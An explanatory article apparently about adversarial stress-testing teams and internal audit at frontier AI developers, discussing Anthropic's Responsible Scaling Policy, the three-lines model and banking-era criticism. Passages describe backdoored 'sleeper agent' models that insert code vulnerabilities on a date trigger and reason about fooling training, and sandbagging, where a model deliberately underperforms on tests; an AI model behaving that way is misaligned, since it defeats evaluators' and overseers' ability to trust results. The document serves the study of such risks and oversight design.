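# Adversarial Review Teams and Internal Audit for Frontier AI Safety

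## Evaluations, safety policies and the three lines of responsibility

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Before they release a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and decide what protections it needs. The same company builds the model, tests it and profits from its release, so it has good reason to want a check on its work. Adversarial review teams and internal audit are two such checks. A review team works within management and looks for mistakes in the tests, the protections and the reasoning. Internal audit reports to the board of directors on whether the company's whole system for managing risk works.

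An evaluation is a test of what a model can do (its capability) or tends to do (its alignment). A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as a classifier, a program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. A safety policy is a published framework stating which capabilities a developer tests for and what the developer does when a model has them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, voluntarily adopted its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has rewritten it several times since.

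### One release decision

Suppose a developer with a policy like Anthropic's wants to sell access to a new model that is clearly more capable than its last one. One of the developer's worries is biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for this risk, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

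The developer's evaluation team has to find out how close the new model comes. It might start with a set of questions, then run a trial in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with only a search engine. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) notes that question sets are quick to run but may not reflect real-world risk, and that human trials take a lot of time and need good expert baselines and enough participants to give a meaningful signal.

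Either test can also give too low a result when nobody is hiding anything. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, and too little of it (under-elicitation) makes a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic (2026) records such a lapse on its public page of policy updates. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers). Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. The review also found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation. The delay was trivial, but it shows how a deadline can conflict with good testing, and Anthropic responded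 by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

Evaluations produce numbers, but the threshold is a written description, so someone has to decide which results would meet it. Anthropic at first fixed in advance which test results would count as alarming. That made it harder to relax the standard later under production pressure, though the company conceded that the resulting lines could be crude or arbitrary. In October 2024 it switched to requiring an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. This leaves more to judgement, and two honest experts could reach different conclusions from the same results. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

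If the developer decides that its model crosses the biological threshold, it needs safeguards. Anthropic commits to classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), and security measures against theft of the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the model. Engineers attack the system, fix what breaks and attack it again, but they test only the attacks they think of. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt. Safeguards can also weaken after testing ends, for instance if a team widens an exemption for one customer and then another. Anthropic promises to track and report noteworthy deviations from the safeguards it has described, but it can do this only if somebody notices them.

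The developer then writes a risk report, which is an argument, with evidence, about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Its own experts assess the risks and write the draft, and colleagues then comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The drafters can describe every test accurately and still omit a route to harm that nobody considered. The report can also be out of date, because it covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication.

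At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with the internal comments, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They can weigh only the doubts that reach them, and a caveat that an evaluator thought important may have been cut to half a sentence by the time they read it. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff who interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and approves releases under it, and so is partly judging their own work.

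Finally, once the two executives have approved a risk report, they send it, the internal feedback and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board therefore usually learns of the decision rather than making it. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the company's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Almost everything the directors read comes from the managers they oversee. If the evaluators missed a capability and no colleague caught it, the documents the board receives will agree with one another but share the same error.

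### The three lines

Banks and other large companies faced this problem long before AI developers did, and many divide the work of managing risk into three "lines". The UK's Financial Services Authority observed in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a short history by the risk-software vendor Protecht. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the internal audit profession's best-known body, published its own version in 2013 and revised it in 2020, dropping "defence" from the title. On July 8, 2026, the IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a new statement that keeps the core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

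The risk-management writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, quotes the new definitions. The first line is management, which "owns and manages risks" and designs and runs the processes and controls for them. The second line uses specialist knowledge to support, monitor and challenge the first, so that the company manages risk and complies with its rules better. Marks finds this definition so broad that it is hard to tell who falls outside it. The third line is internal audit, which gives "independent and objective assurance" on whether all of these processes are effective. It may also offer advice, as long as it takes on no management responsibility.

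The IIA's glossary defines assurance as a statement intended to raise stakeholders' confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management or controls, when compared with established criteria. For an AI developer, this means an evidence-backed statement that a process or safeguard works as claimed. For example, the claim "Our classifier blocks requests for help with pathogens" becomes assurance only when someone has checked the classifier against a stated standard and reported the result, with the evidence, to the people who rely on it.

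In the release example, the people who run the evaluations, build the safeguards and draft the risk report belong to the first line. Anthropic itself counts evaluators there, and they produce the results that a reviewer has to question. One could still argue for putting them in the second line, since their whole purpose is safety and they monitor the people who train the model. The colleagues who look for weaknesses in the draft are doing second-line work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are management, which in the IIA's 2020 text covers both the first and second lines. The board is the governing body above all three lines and has no number. The IIA granted that it could logically count as a line, and warned against reading the numbers as a sequence, since all the roles operate at once.

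None of the steps in the example belongs to the third line. An internal auditor would examine whether the company's evaluations, reviews and reports work as management describes them, rather than decide whether this particular model is safe, and would report directly to the board. The directors would then have information that does not pass through the executives who approved the release. The second line cannot fully provide this because its roles are, in the IIA's 2020 wording, "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. According to the IIA's guidance on oversight, internal audit's assurance gives the governing body the highest degree of objectivity and confidence available from within the organisation.

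### How the idea reached AI companies

Researchers as well as companies have argued for borrowing this arrangement. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that developers should adopt existing good practice in risk management where it fits and devise new methods only for problems that need them. Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, and a board needs an accurate picture of its company's risk. Schuett also distinguished two meanings of "internal audit". People often use the term for any audit that a company carries out on itself, such as a test of one model by its own staff. The third line is internal audit in the narrower sense used in corporate governance: a specific function that is independent of senior management, evaluates risk management, control and governance, and reports to the board.

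Anthropic started with the second line. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, announced an Alignment Stress-Testing team. Its other initial members were Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid. Anthropic had given the team a mandate to attack its alignment techniques and evaluations, show by experiment how its strategies could fail, and look hard for evidence that the company needed to change course. Hubinger thought that finding nothing very dangerous after a serious and sceptical effort would be some reassurance but no guarantee.

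Four months later, Anthropic used the auditors' language, saying it saw value in a "second line of defense" of teams that take a more adversarial approach to its core work. The stress-testing team had begun to probe the company's evaluations, interventions and overall execution of the policy, and had already sent the board comments on Claude 3 Opus, then a new model. Anthropic was also looking for a risk manager to develop more independent checks. It was tentative about the third line, saying that it "may make sense to build out a bespoke internal audit function over time".

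Anthropic added this kind of review to its written policy in October 2024. It had to prepare a capability report on what a model could do and, if the model needed stronger protection, a safeguards report on whether that protection was good enough. It also had to seek internal criticism of both. Risk reports have since replaced these two documents, and the July 2026 policy keeps the internal feedback step without assigning it to a named team.

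### Reviewing reports and building bad models

Hubinger described the team's work in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk given soon after the October 2024 revision. Half of that work was the review that the policy now required. Before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision, the team looked for flaws in each capability report and safeguards report and gave its opinion on what might go wrong.

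The other half was research on model organisms of misalignment. The AXRP podcast episode *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) explains that researchers create AI models with some type of misalignment to study how it arises and whether it can be removed, much as biologists give mice a disease in order to study it. In the best-known case, the "Sleeper Agents" work, Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to insert vulnerabilities into computer code when they took the date to be the following year. The models also reasoned in writing about how to fool their training. Standard methods for training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless failed to remove the behaviour from these models. The experiment shows that the usual remedy might not work if a model came to behave this way. It is not evidence that ordinary training produces the behaviour, because the researchers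 put it there on purpose.

That result links the research to the reviewing, because it gives reviewers a concrete counterexample when a safeguards report rests on the claim that safety training has removed any harmful tendencies. Hubinger saw two uses for such models. They could serve as test cases for arguments that advanced systems are safe, if developers learn to make such arguments soundly. Otherwise, they would be evidence of danger that could justify a pause or some other drastic step. When the team was founded, it recognised a risk in the first use. Once a company has tuned its methods until they fix a particular model, success on that model is weak evidence of how the methods would do on a new one. The team therefore expected to keep some of its models back from the people developing the techniques.

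Ordinary red-teaming targets the model itself. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Red Team that it says tests AI systems to learn the full extent of their current capabilities. In the release example, a red-teamer might try to get the new model, past its classifiers, to explain how to grow a pathogen. If the attempt succeeds, the safeguards engineers have a weakness to fix. A stress-tester examines the test and the conclusion the company drew from it. They check whether the attackers had as much time and skill as the people the policy is meant to stop, and whether the warning score would have appeared before the model became dangerous. A test can fail these checks even if the model survives every red-team attack, and the company then has to fix the test because patching the model does not help.

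When the team was founded, it was not going to run the evaluations that the policy called for. But by May 2024 Anthropic listed it, along with the Frontier Red Team and two others, among the teams that built evaluations and improved the methods behind them. The IIA's model permits this, since first-line and second-line roles "may be blended or separated". However, someone who helped build an evaluation is not well placed to find its flaws.

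## How an adversarial review team differs from internal audit

At a frontier AI developer, an adversarial review team and internal audit may both examine the same evaluation. The review team typically looks for ways the evaluation could have given the wrong answer, while the auditors check whether the company has a sound process for running evaluations and whether staff followed it.

| | Stress-testing team (second line) | Internal audit (third line) |
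|---|---|---|
| Reports to | The executives who decide on release; the board sometimes sees its comments | The board, usually through its audit committee |
| Judges against | Failures that its members can imagine | Criteria that exist beforehand, such as the safety policy |
| Method | Experiments, attacks, repeat tests, sceptical reading of drafts | Records, interviews, attending meetings |
| Expertise | Machine learning and the risk in question | Controls and evidence, with some knowledge of AI |
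| Timing | Before a release decision, often close to a deadline | According to an audit plan, often after the event |
| Part in the work it reviews | May help to build evaluations and safeguards | May advise, but takes no management responsibility |
| Tends to miss | Good procedures that nobody carried out | Weak procedures that staff carried out correctly |

Anthropic's stress-testing team advised the executives who made the release decision. The board saw the team's comments on possible under-elicitation in the tests of Claude 3 Opus because the company chose to pass them on. Anthropic also summarised the comments in a report to the US Department of Commerce. An internal auditor, by contrast, routinely reports to the board. A review team and an internal auditor also tell the board different things. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer reports how large the risks are and what the company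 is doing about them, while the chief audit executive (the head of internal audit) tells the board how far it can trust that report.

An auditor needs criteria that exist before the audit starts. An accounting firm compares a company's accounts with a recognised accounting standard, and an internal auditor at an AI developer might compare a round of evaluations with the developer's safety policy. A second auditor with the same records should therefore reach much the same conclusion. An adversarial review team has no such criteria. It might start from a failure, such as a model that hides what it can do, and work back to whether the company's tests would reveal it. The review is limited by the team's ideas, so a finding of no problems is hard to interpret without knowing who looked and for how long. Auditors of frontier AI have had a similar problem. When Schuett revised the article in 2024,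 nobody had written an audit methodology for the field, and any new one seemed likely to go out of date quickly.

The two jobs call for different skills. An auditor may never need to run the model, but has to know what counts as good evidence. For example, a log that the testing software wrote at the time is better than a summary someone wrote from memory a week later. Stress-testers have to be good enough at machine learning to get more out of a model than the evaluators did. They also need to know the subject or have access to someone who does. A person who has never worked in a laboratory will struggle to say which parts of the work a beginner gets wrong, and so which kinds of help from a model would matter.

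An adversarial review team usually works to the same deadline as the people it is reviewing, while internal auditors review work less often. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, describe the third line, internal audit, as providing a periodic assessment based on risk, while the first line monitors its own work continuously and in detail. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that audits of a model's behaviour lose value fastest, because models and the techniques for attacking them keep changing. Rules about who may approve a release change much less often, so periodic audits suit them better.

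When auditors give advice, they have to leave others to carry it out. For example, an auditor could tell an evaluation team that its sign-off form is ambiguous, but the team should write the new form and be responsible for it.

### A weak procedure followed and a strong one skipped

Suppose a developer's written procedure for testing biological risk gives the model one attempt at each of 50 laboratory-planning problems. If the model solves 25, the developer treats it as close to the threshold and runs more tests. The evaluation team follows the procedure exactly. It tests the right version of the model, uses all 50 problems, keeps the transcripts and has a second person check the marking. The model solves ten, and the team records a low result.

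An auditor compares an evaluation's transcripts, marking sheets and sign-offs with the written procedure and finds that they match. If the auditor is checking whether staff followed the procedure, the evaluation passes.

A stress-tester would consider the person the policy aims to stop, who has no reason to give up after one attempt. A model that solves ten of 50 problems on single attempts might have a 20% chance of solving each problem on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the model would solve about 45 of the 50 problems, far above the warning line. Or it might solve the same ten problems every time and never solve the other 40, however many tries it had. The single-attempt score is compatible with both cases and everything in between. An attacker would also have to recognise the successful answer, which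 may be hard for a beginner. The stress-tester can narrow the range by giving the model ten tries at a sample of the problems, and should not accept the low result until somebody has done so. Some of Anthropic's own evaluations had a broadly similar gap in the first year of its policy, when they lacked best-of-N.

The auditor could still catch the problem. Internal audit covers whether controls are adequate as well as whether people carry them out, so a weak procedure is within its scope. But adequacy is hard to judge when there is no accepted standard for such a test. Even an auditor who knows no biology could ask who had checked that one attempt was enough, and might find that nobody had. The board would then learn that the company doesn't challenge its own procedures. That is a serious finding, but the board still wouldn't know whether this model was dangerous.

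The stress-testing team can also fail. Its members may share the assumption behind the procedure if they helped write it, and they may only read the report if they have just two days before the decision.

Now suppose the procedure is strong. The model gets ten attempts and can use search tools, and the company must run a trial with human participants on the version it intends to sell. A week before release, further training changes the model, and nobody repeats the human trial. The draft risk report describes the procedure accurately but gives the figures from the earlier version without saying so.

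A stress-tester who reads this draft will look for ways the procedure could fail and find few. Unless they ask whether the work took place, they will probably call the evidence strong. An auditor asks for the record of the human trial on the final version and finds none. This requires access to the records and the habit of asking for them, but no special insight into AI. However, the audit may come months after the release, too late for this model, though the finding can still help with the next one. Stress-testers who reran part of the evaluation might notice the problem sooner, because their results would not match those in the draft.

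If a company does not bring different kinds of assurance together, Schuett writes, its board may, for example, believe that the safety framework is effective without knowing that the company has not implemented parts of it. In the second case above, a favourable opinion from the stress-testers would encourage that belief.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

The benefit Schuett discusses at most length is that auditors would find risk management practices that do not work, mainly in evaluations. A developer may never test for some dangerous capability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, what other companies test for. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to real-world behaviour, so auditors could try to predict later evaluation results from early ones, which would help executives judge how much weight to give the results.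 The people who build a model often test it too and may play down bad news, consciously or not, so auditors could oversee the discussion of results and challenge biased readings. Finally, a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors with enough technical skill could look for this themselves, perhaps as Anthropic's stress-testing team does.

Several of these proposals would have auditors doing second-line work. An auditor who joins the discussion of results and argues for a different interpretation has helped shape the conclusion, and is then less well placed to tell the board whether the company reached it properly. Schuett's proposal for the safety policy fits the third line better. Many of these policies commit the developer to pause if its safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have a strong incentive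 to decide that the safeguards are good enough, and they may comply only superficially. Auditors could check for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. For security, they could hire an outside team to attack the company's systems and check its practices against published standards.

Internal audit could also benefit the board. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. This is a principal-agent problem, because the directors are responsible for overseeing risk but the managers who act for them know more about it. Schuett gives the cautionary example of OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Some of the directors involved, who had reportedly felt that Altman withheld important information from them, later had to resign. Schuett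 concedes that many details were not public and that it is difficult to tell what internal audit would have changed. The episode shows how important a board's information can be, but it is weak evidence that internal audit would improve it.

Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers, while acknowledging that it does not usually have this role. An engineer might believe that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer has more reason to trust an auditor than a manager, because the auditor is independent of management and can go to the board. Since the auditor works for the company, the engineer can also describe the evidence without sending sensitive information outside. In May 2024, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, under which staff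 could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about failures to follow its policy. That works for many complaints, but an employee who objects to a release that the officer approved would want to report to someone else.

Schuett first concedes that internal audit can cause friction. Researchers and executives may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and may resist them if they fear that an audit will expose flaws in their work. Audits could also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. Schuett finds it plausible that auditors would still have discovered flaws in the risk assessment methods, and that fixing them and repeating the assessment might have taken further weeks or months. Schuett argues that such a delay can serve the company as well as the public, and points out that Alphabet's market value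 fell by $100 billion, or 9%, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example shows that a hurried launch can be expensive, but not that an internal auditor would have prevented the mistakes, since checking a chatbot's answers before a demonstration is the product team's job.

Capture is a more serious worry, because senior managers can informally influence an audit function that is independent on paper. Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle for every audit function. External auditors and independent red teams are therefore an important complement. The value of internal audit also depends on whether the auditors are able and willing to find problems. Few candidates know both auditing and AI, so developers would have to train auditors in AI, train AI governance specialists in auditing, or both.

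Schuett concludes that these limits do not outweigh the benefits and that developers should plan for them. This is a judgement, since the article quantifies neither the limits nor the benefits. The conclusion is most persuasive for checking compliance with the safety policy and the quality of the board's information, where a company needs someone independent to ask fairly ordinary questions. It is less persuasive for judging the quality of a particular evaluation, because an auditor would then need the same hard-to-find skills as a stress-tester.

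### What studies of internal audit have found

Internal audit has existed as a discipline since the 1930s, so researchers have had time to study it in other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with better financial performance (Jiang, Messier and Wood, 2020), a decline in perceived risk (Carcello and colleagues, 2020) and stronger internal controls (Lin and colleagues, 2011; Oussii and Taktak, 2018). Three others connect it with better fraud prevention. Steinbart and colleagues (2012), whose work is perhaps the closest to an AI developer's concerns, found that internal audits of IT can improve information security. Schuett reports the direction of these results but not their size.

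An association of this kind can arise even if the auditors achieve nothing. A careful board might set up a good audit function and also hire good managers, and the managers might be the reason the company does well. A company might also have more auditors because it is profitable and can afford them. A simple comparison can also make effective auditors look useless, because a company that looks harder for fraud may record more of it even if the true amount has fallen. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something like a company that chose at random which departments to audit first, or a law that forced some firms but not other similar ones to set up an audit function.

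The choice of outcome also matters, because perceived risk can fall when the risk itself has not. Managers may feel safer after an audit because they fixed something, or just because an auditor came. A company can also observe profits and fraud every year, while an AI developer mainly wants to prevent catastrophes that should never happen even once. A team could be good at catching false expense claims but of little use in spotting a badly designed biological evaluation.

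The studies cover a wide range of outcomes and make it more plausible that internal audit is useful, but they do not show how much safer it would make a developer. Schuett suggests studying the first developer to set up an internal audit function. This would help show how the function works in practice, although one company is too small a sample for much of a statistical test.

### Criticism from banking

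Banks had widely adopted the three lines before the financial crisis and the scandals that followed. UK taxpayers' cash outlay on bailing out the banks peaked at £133 billion. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines appeared to have promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge front-line colleagues effectively. Much of the system had become box-ticking, with people following processes without exercising judgement. This is close to the first hypothetical above, in which everybody follows a bad procedure and the records look excellent.

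The Commission was especially scathing about senior bankers who avoided blame by saying that everyone had been party to a decision, which it called the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence. Several layers of checking can make this excuse easier, because each group of checkers can blame another for a missed problem. An evaluator who knows that stress-testers will look at a result may check it less carefully, while the stress-testers may assume that the evaluator has already dealt with the basics.

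Arndorfer and Minto describe four weaknesses. Banks paid first-line staff mainly for making money, which conflicted with their duty to control risk. Second-line teams might formally report to the board but deal with senior management every day, and could gradually adopt the views of the people they were supposed to challenge. They also often lacked the expertise to question complex models, partly because first-line jobs paid considerably better. Internal audit relied on its own assessment of where the risks lay, so if that assessment was wrong, it would spend its time in the wrong places.

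Société Générale is an example of a weak second line. The trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised speculative positions at the bank for more than a year. The second line, made up of the back office and risk control departments, noticed irregularities and made several inquiries, but Kerviel lied and nobody challenged his answers forcefully enough. A stress-testing team is in much the same position when it sends comments on an evaluation and receives a confident reply.

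Internal auditors at UBS reviewed the trading desk that handled derivatives based on US mortgages and found weak controls, but took several months to validate and finalise their report. The delay proved critical, and the bank's mortgage losses in 2007 nearly led to its collapse. Slow reporting could be even more damaging at an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that major model releases came roughly every 110 days. At that pace, an audit report that took four months to finish could arrive after the next model had been released.

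Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) observe in *Three Lines of Defence* that the three lines of defence model has opaque origins and untested effectiveness, and that firms' controls receive little external validation. They ask whether the model gives a false sense of security, and note the argument that spreading responsibility for risk makes people less accountable for it. But Schuett also quotes them as calling it "the most carefully articulated risk management system" so far developed. Both judgements can be right, since a framework can be well thought out and still untested.

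The model is also hard to test because firms mean different things by it. Mabwe, Ring and Webb, in *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions*, found no common understanding of it, and some of the institutions had split the first line into 1a and 1b. Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor (2020), in *Blurred lines*, interviewed 19 financial services workers, nine in the first line and ten in the second. Many in the front line said that they had managed risk the same way before the model arrived, and that only the labels were new. If that is common, comparing firms that have adopted the model with firms that have not may show little more than a difference in vocabulary.

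### Replies and the 2020 revision

Defenders of the model mostly blame the way companies have used it. The consultancy Oliver Wyman replied to this kind of criticism by arguing that the three lines worked badly mainly because its clients adopted them without much confidence in them. Supporters quoted in Risk.net's *The three lines of defence* likewise say that the model can prevent unauthorised trading if a bank implements it properly and acts on the alarms it raises. The Société Générale case gives them some support, because staff did raise questions and a more stubborn second line might have stopped the trader. But if every failure is blamed on bad implementation, no failure can count as evidence against the model. Oliver Wyman also has an interest in this diagnosis because it advises on risk management. One senior risk manager at a large US bank put progress towards a mature version of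 the model at about 80%, up from 30% three or four years earlier. Even on that favourable estimate, a supposedly simple framework has taken a well-resourced bank many years to put into practice.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards recommended giving the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit direct access to the board and much stronger protection for their independence. It also wanted banks to assign every key responsibility to a named senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or sharing the decision with a committee. At an AI developer, one person would then be responsible for whether the biological evaluation is good enough, however many teams had commented on it.

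Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line, made up of external auditors and supervisors who would share more information with internal auditors. Outsiders face less pressure from management and may bring expertise the company lacks. The proposal does less to fix blurred responsibility, since it adds another group that everyone else can assume will catch the problem. Arndorfer and Minto recognised part of this risk, warning that poor information flows between the parties could create new problems and that more information is not always better.

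In 2020 the IIA revised the model to try to answer some of the criticism. According to Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model*, it dropped "defence" from the name because of complaints that the word made people concentrate on reducing risk, when a company also needs to take sensible risks. That complaint may be fair in general, but it is almost the opposite of Parliament's, which was that banks had taken far too much risk while feeling safe.

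The freedom to combine first-line and second-line roles is more relevant to blurred responsibility. The Chartered IIA's *New lines*, a commentary from the profession's UK and Irish body, argues that worry about crossing or blurring lines has too often been used as a reason to keep teams in silos. A stress-tester who never talks to evaluators will indeed understand their tests less well, and a small developer may not have enough specialists to staff two separate teams. But a company that lets people hold several roles has to be clearer about who is accountable for what, and the flexible wording does not specify this.

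The old problems remained in 2023, when the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry standards body, reviewed how firms were using the model. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *FMSB publishes spotlight review on the three lines model*, the review credited the model with focusing attention on risk management and on checks and balances, but also found siloed knowledge, disputed accountability, excessive duplication and concerns about expertise. The IIA's new statement of July 2026 says more about accountability, independence and coordination, according to Mims, and IIA Nederland's *Statements of Position* (2026) notes that it highlights the chief audit executive's part in coordinating the work. That coordination may reduce duplication, but management still has to decide who is responsible for each evaluation and give the people who challenge it enough standing to insist on an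 answer.

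## What companies have in place and what the law asks for

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that AI developers commissioned outside tests of particular models and held security certifications, but the researchers saw little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and given outsiders a larger role in it, and the European Union has begun to enforce its rules for the most capable models. Neither the EU's code of practice nor the laws of California and New York require an adversarial review team. Only the EU's code comes close to requiring internal audit.

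### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments". With fewer fixed rules, more depends on the argument in each risk report, which makes the people who challenge that argument more important.

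Anthropic promises to seek "comprehensive internal feedback" on every risk report but does not specify who must give it. Its policy therefore does not require the Alignment Stress-Testing team to review the reports, although the team may still do so. Anthropic could satisfy the wording by collecting comments from any knowledgeable employees, including people who work for the drafters.

The promise also covers only the regular risk reports, and the policy does not expressly extend it to the separate analysis that Anthropic publishes when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. Under the written policy alone, a stress-tester might first comment on a model months after customers had begun using it. Anthropic may well do more in practice. For example, its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the company reviews models before it uses them internally.

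Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, mostly in small ways. Version 3.1, in April, clarified how the company uses internal feedback. The drafters may now use it to improve the report, which is sensible, but a corrected draft can hide how serious the original objection was. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive the feedback, which solves the problem if the comments reach them unedited. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Trust new powers over external review. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and the rules for analyses between reports.

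Version 3.4, in July, reduced the number of employees entitled to read a completely unredacted risk report. All staff with regular clearance could previously read it, but Anthropic now promises to share it with at least 200 employees and give the rest a minimally redacted version. Anthropic made the change because some information is both important to the assessment and highly sensitive. Having 200 readers makes it harder for the company to leave something important out of the public version unnoticed, but it doesn't replace an assigned reviewer, since each reader may assume that somebody else is checking the difficult parts. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2, 2026.

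The policy also provides for two checks on whether Anthropic follows it. The company will "regularly" review its own implementation, and about once a year it will commission a third party to assess whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The third party does not assess whether the company's conclusions were right. Neither check is internal audit in the third-line sense. Anthropic does not specify who carries out the internal review, how independent the reviewers are or whether the board sees the result. It also does not promise to publish the third party's findings.

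### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the strongest outside check in Anthropic's structure. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees who have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

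Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to require an external review of a risk report or any section of it. The review may be public or private. Anthropic must get the Trust's approval for the external reviewers it chooses. The reviewer must have no financial stake in Anthropic, and its reputation and revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to hire it. The policy also entitles the trustees to regular briefings on model training, evaluations and safeguards.

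Unless the Trust asks for one, Anthropic has to arrange a full external review only when the risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that the omissions are that serious. Whether a model is highly capable depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is crossed if, for example, AI helps double the pace of progress in AI capabilities.

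On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

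They leave it unclear whether external review is now compulsory. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, so the company could argue that it has no such model yet. But the threshold explicitly covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, and the policy describes the threshold as reflecting the definition of a highly capable model. The next risk report is due by about February 2027, and the Trust could settle the matter by asking for a review regardless of how the definition is interpreted.

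Even a compulsory external review starts after Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but they come too late to inform the decision that the report supported. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

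The Trust's power has limits too. The company's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which looks to him like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees also rely on briefings from Anthropic to know when to ask for a review. An internal auditor who shared findings with the Trust would give them a second source of information.

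### What Anthropic is known to have done

The clearest public evidence of the stress-testing team's work predates version 3.0. Anthropic (2025), a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the company's model Claude Opus 4, includes written reviews by the team and by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The policy did not require the report, because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold. Both reviewers saw evidence that the public did not. Anthropic reported that they agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. It also reported that the exercise led it to revise its threat models substantially. This is a good sign that the reviewers had some influence, although disagreeing is easier in a trial run with no release at stake.

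Anthropic has also obtained outside reviews that its policy apparently did not require. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers that section of the August edition. METR saw a private version of the August report and much other non-public data. Each review covered one section, whereas the full external review in the policy must cover every section. The Trust had not used its new power when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* discussed the August report.

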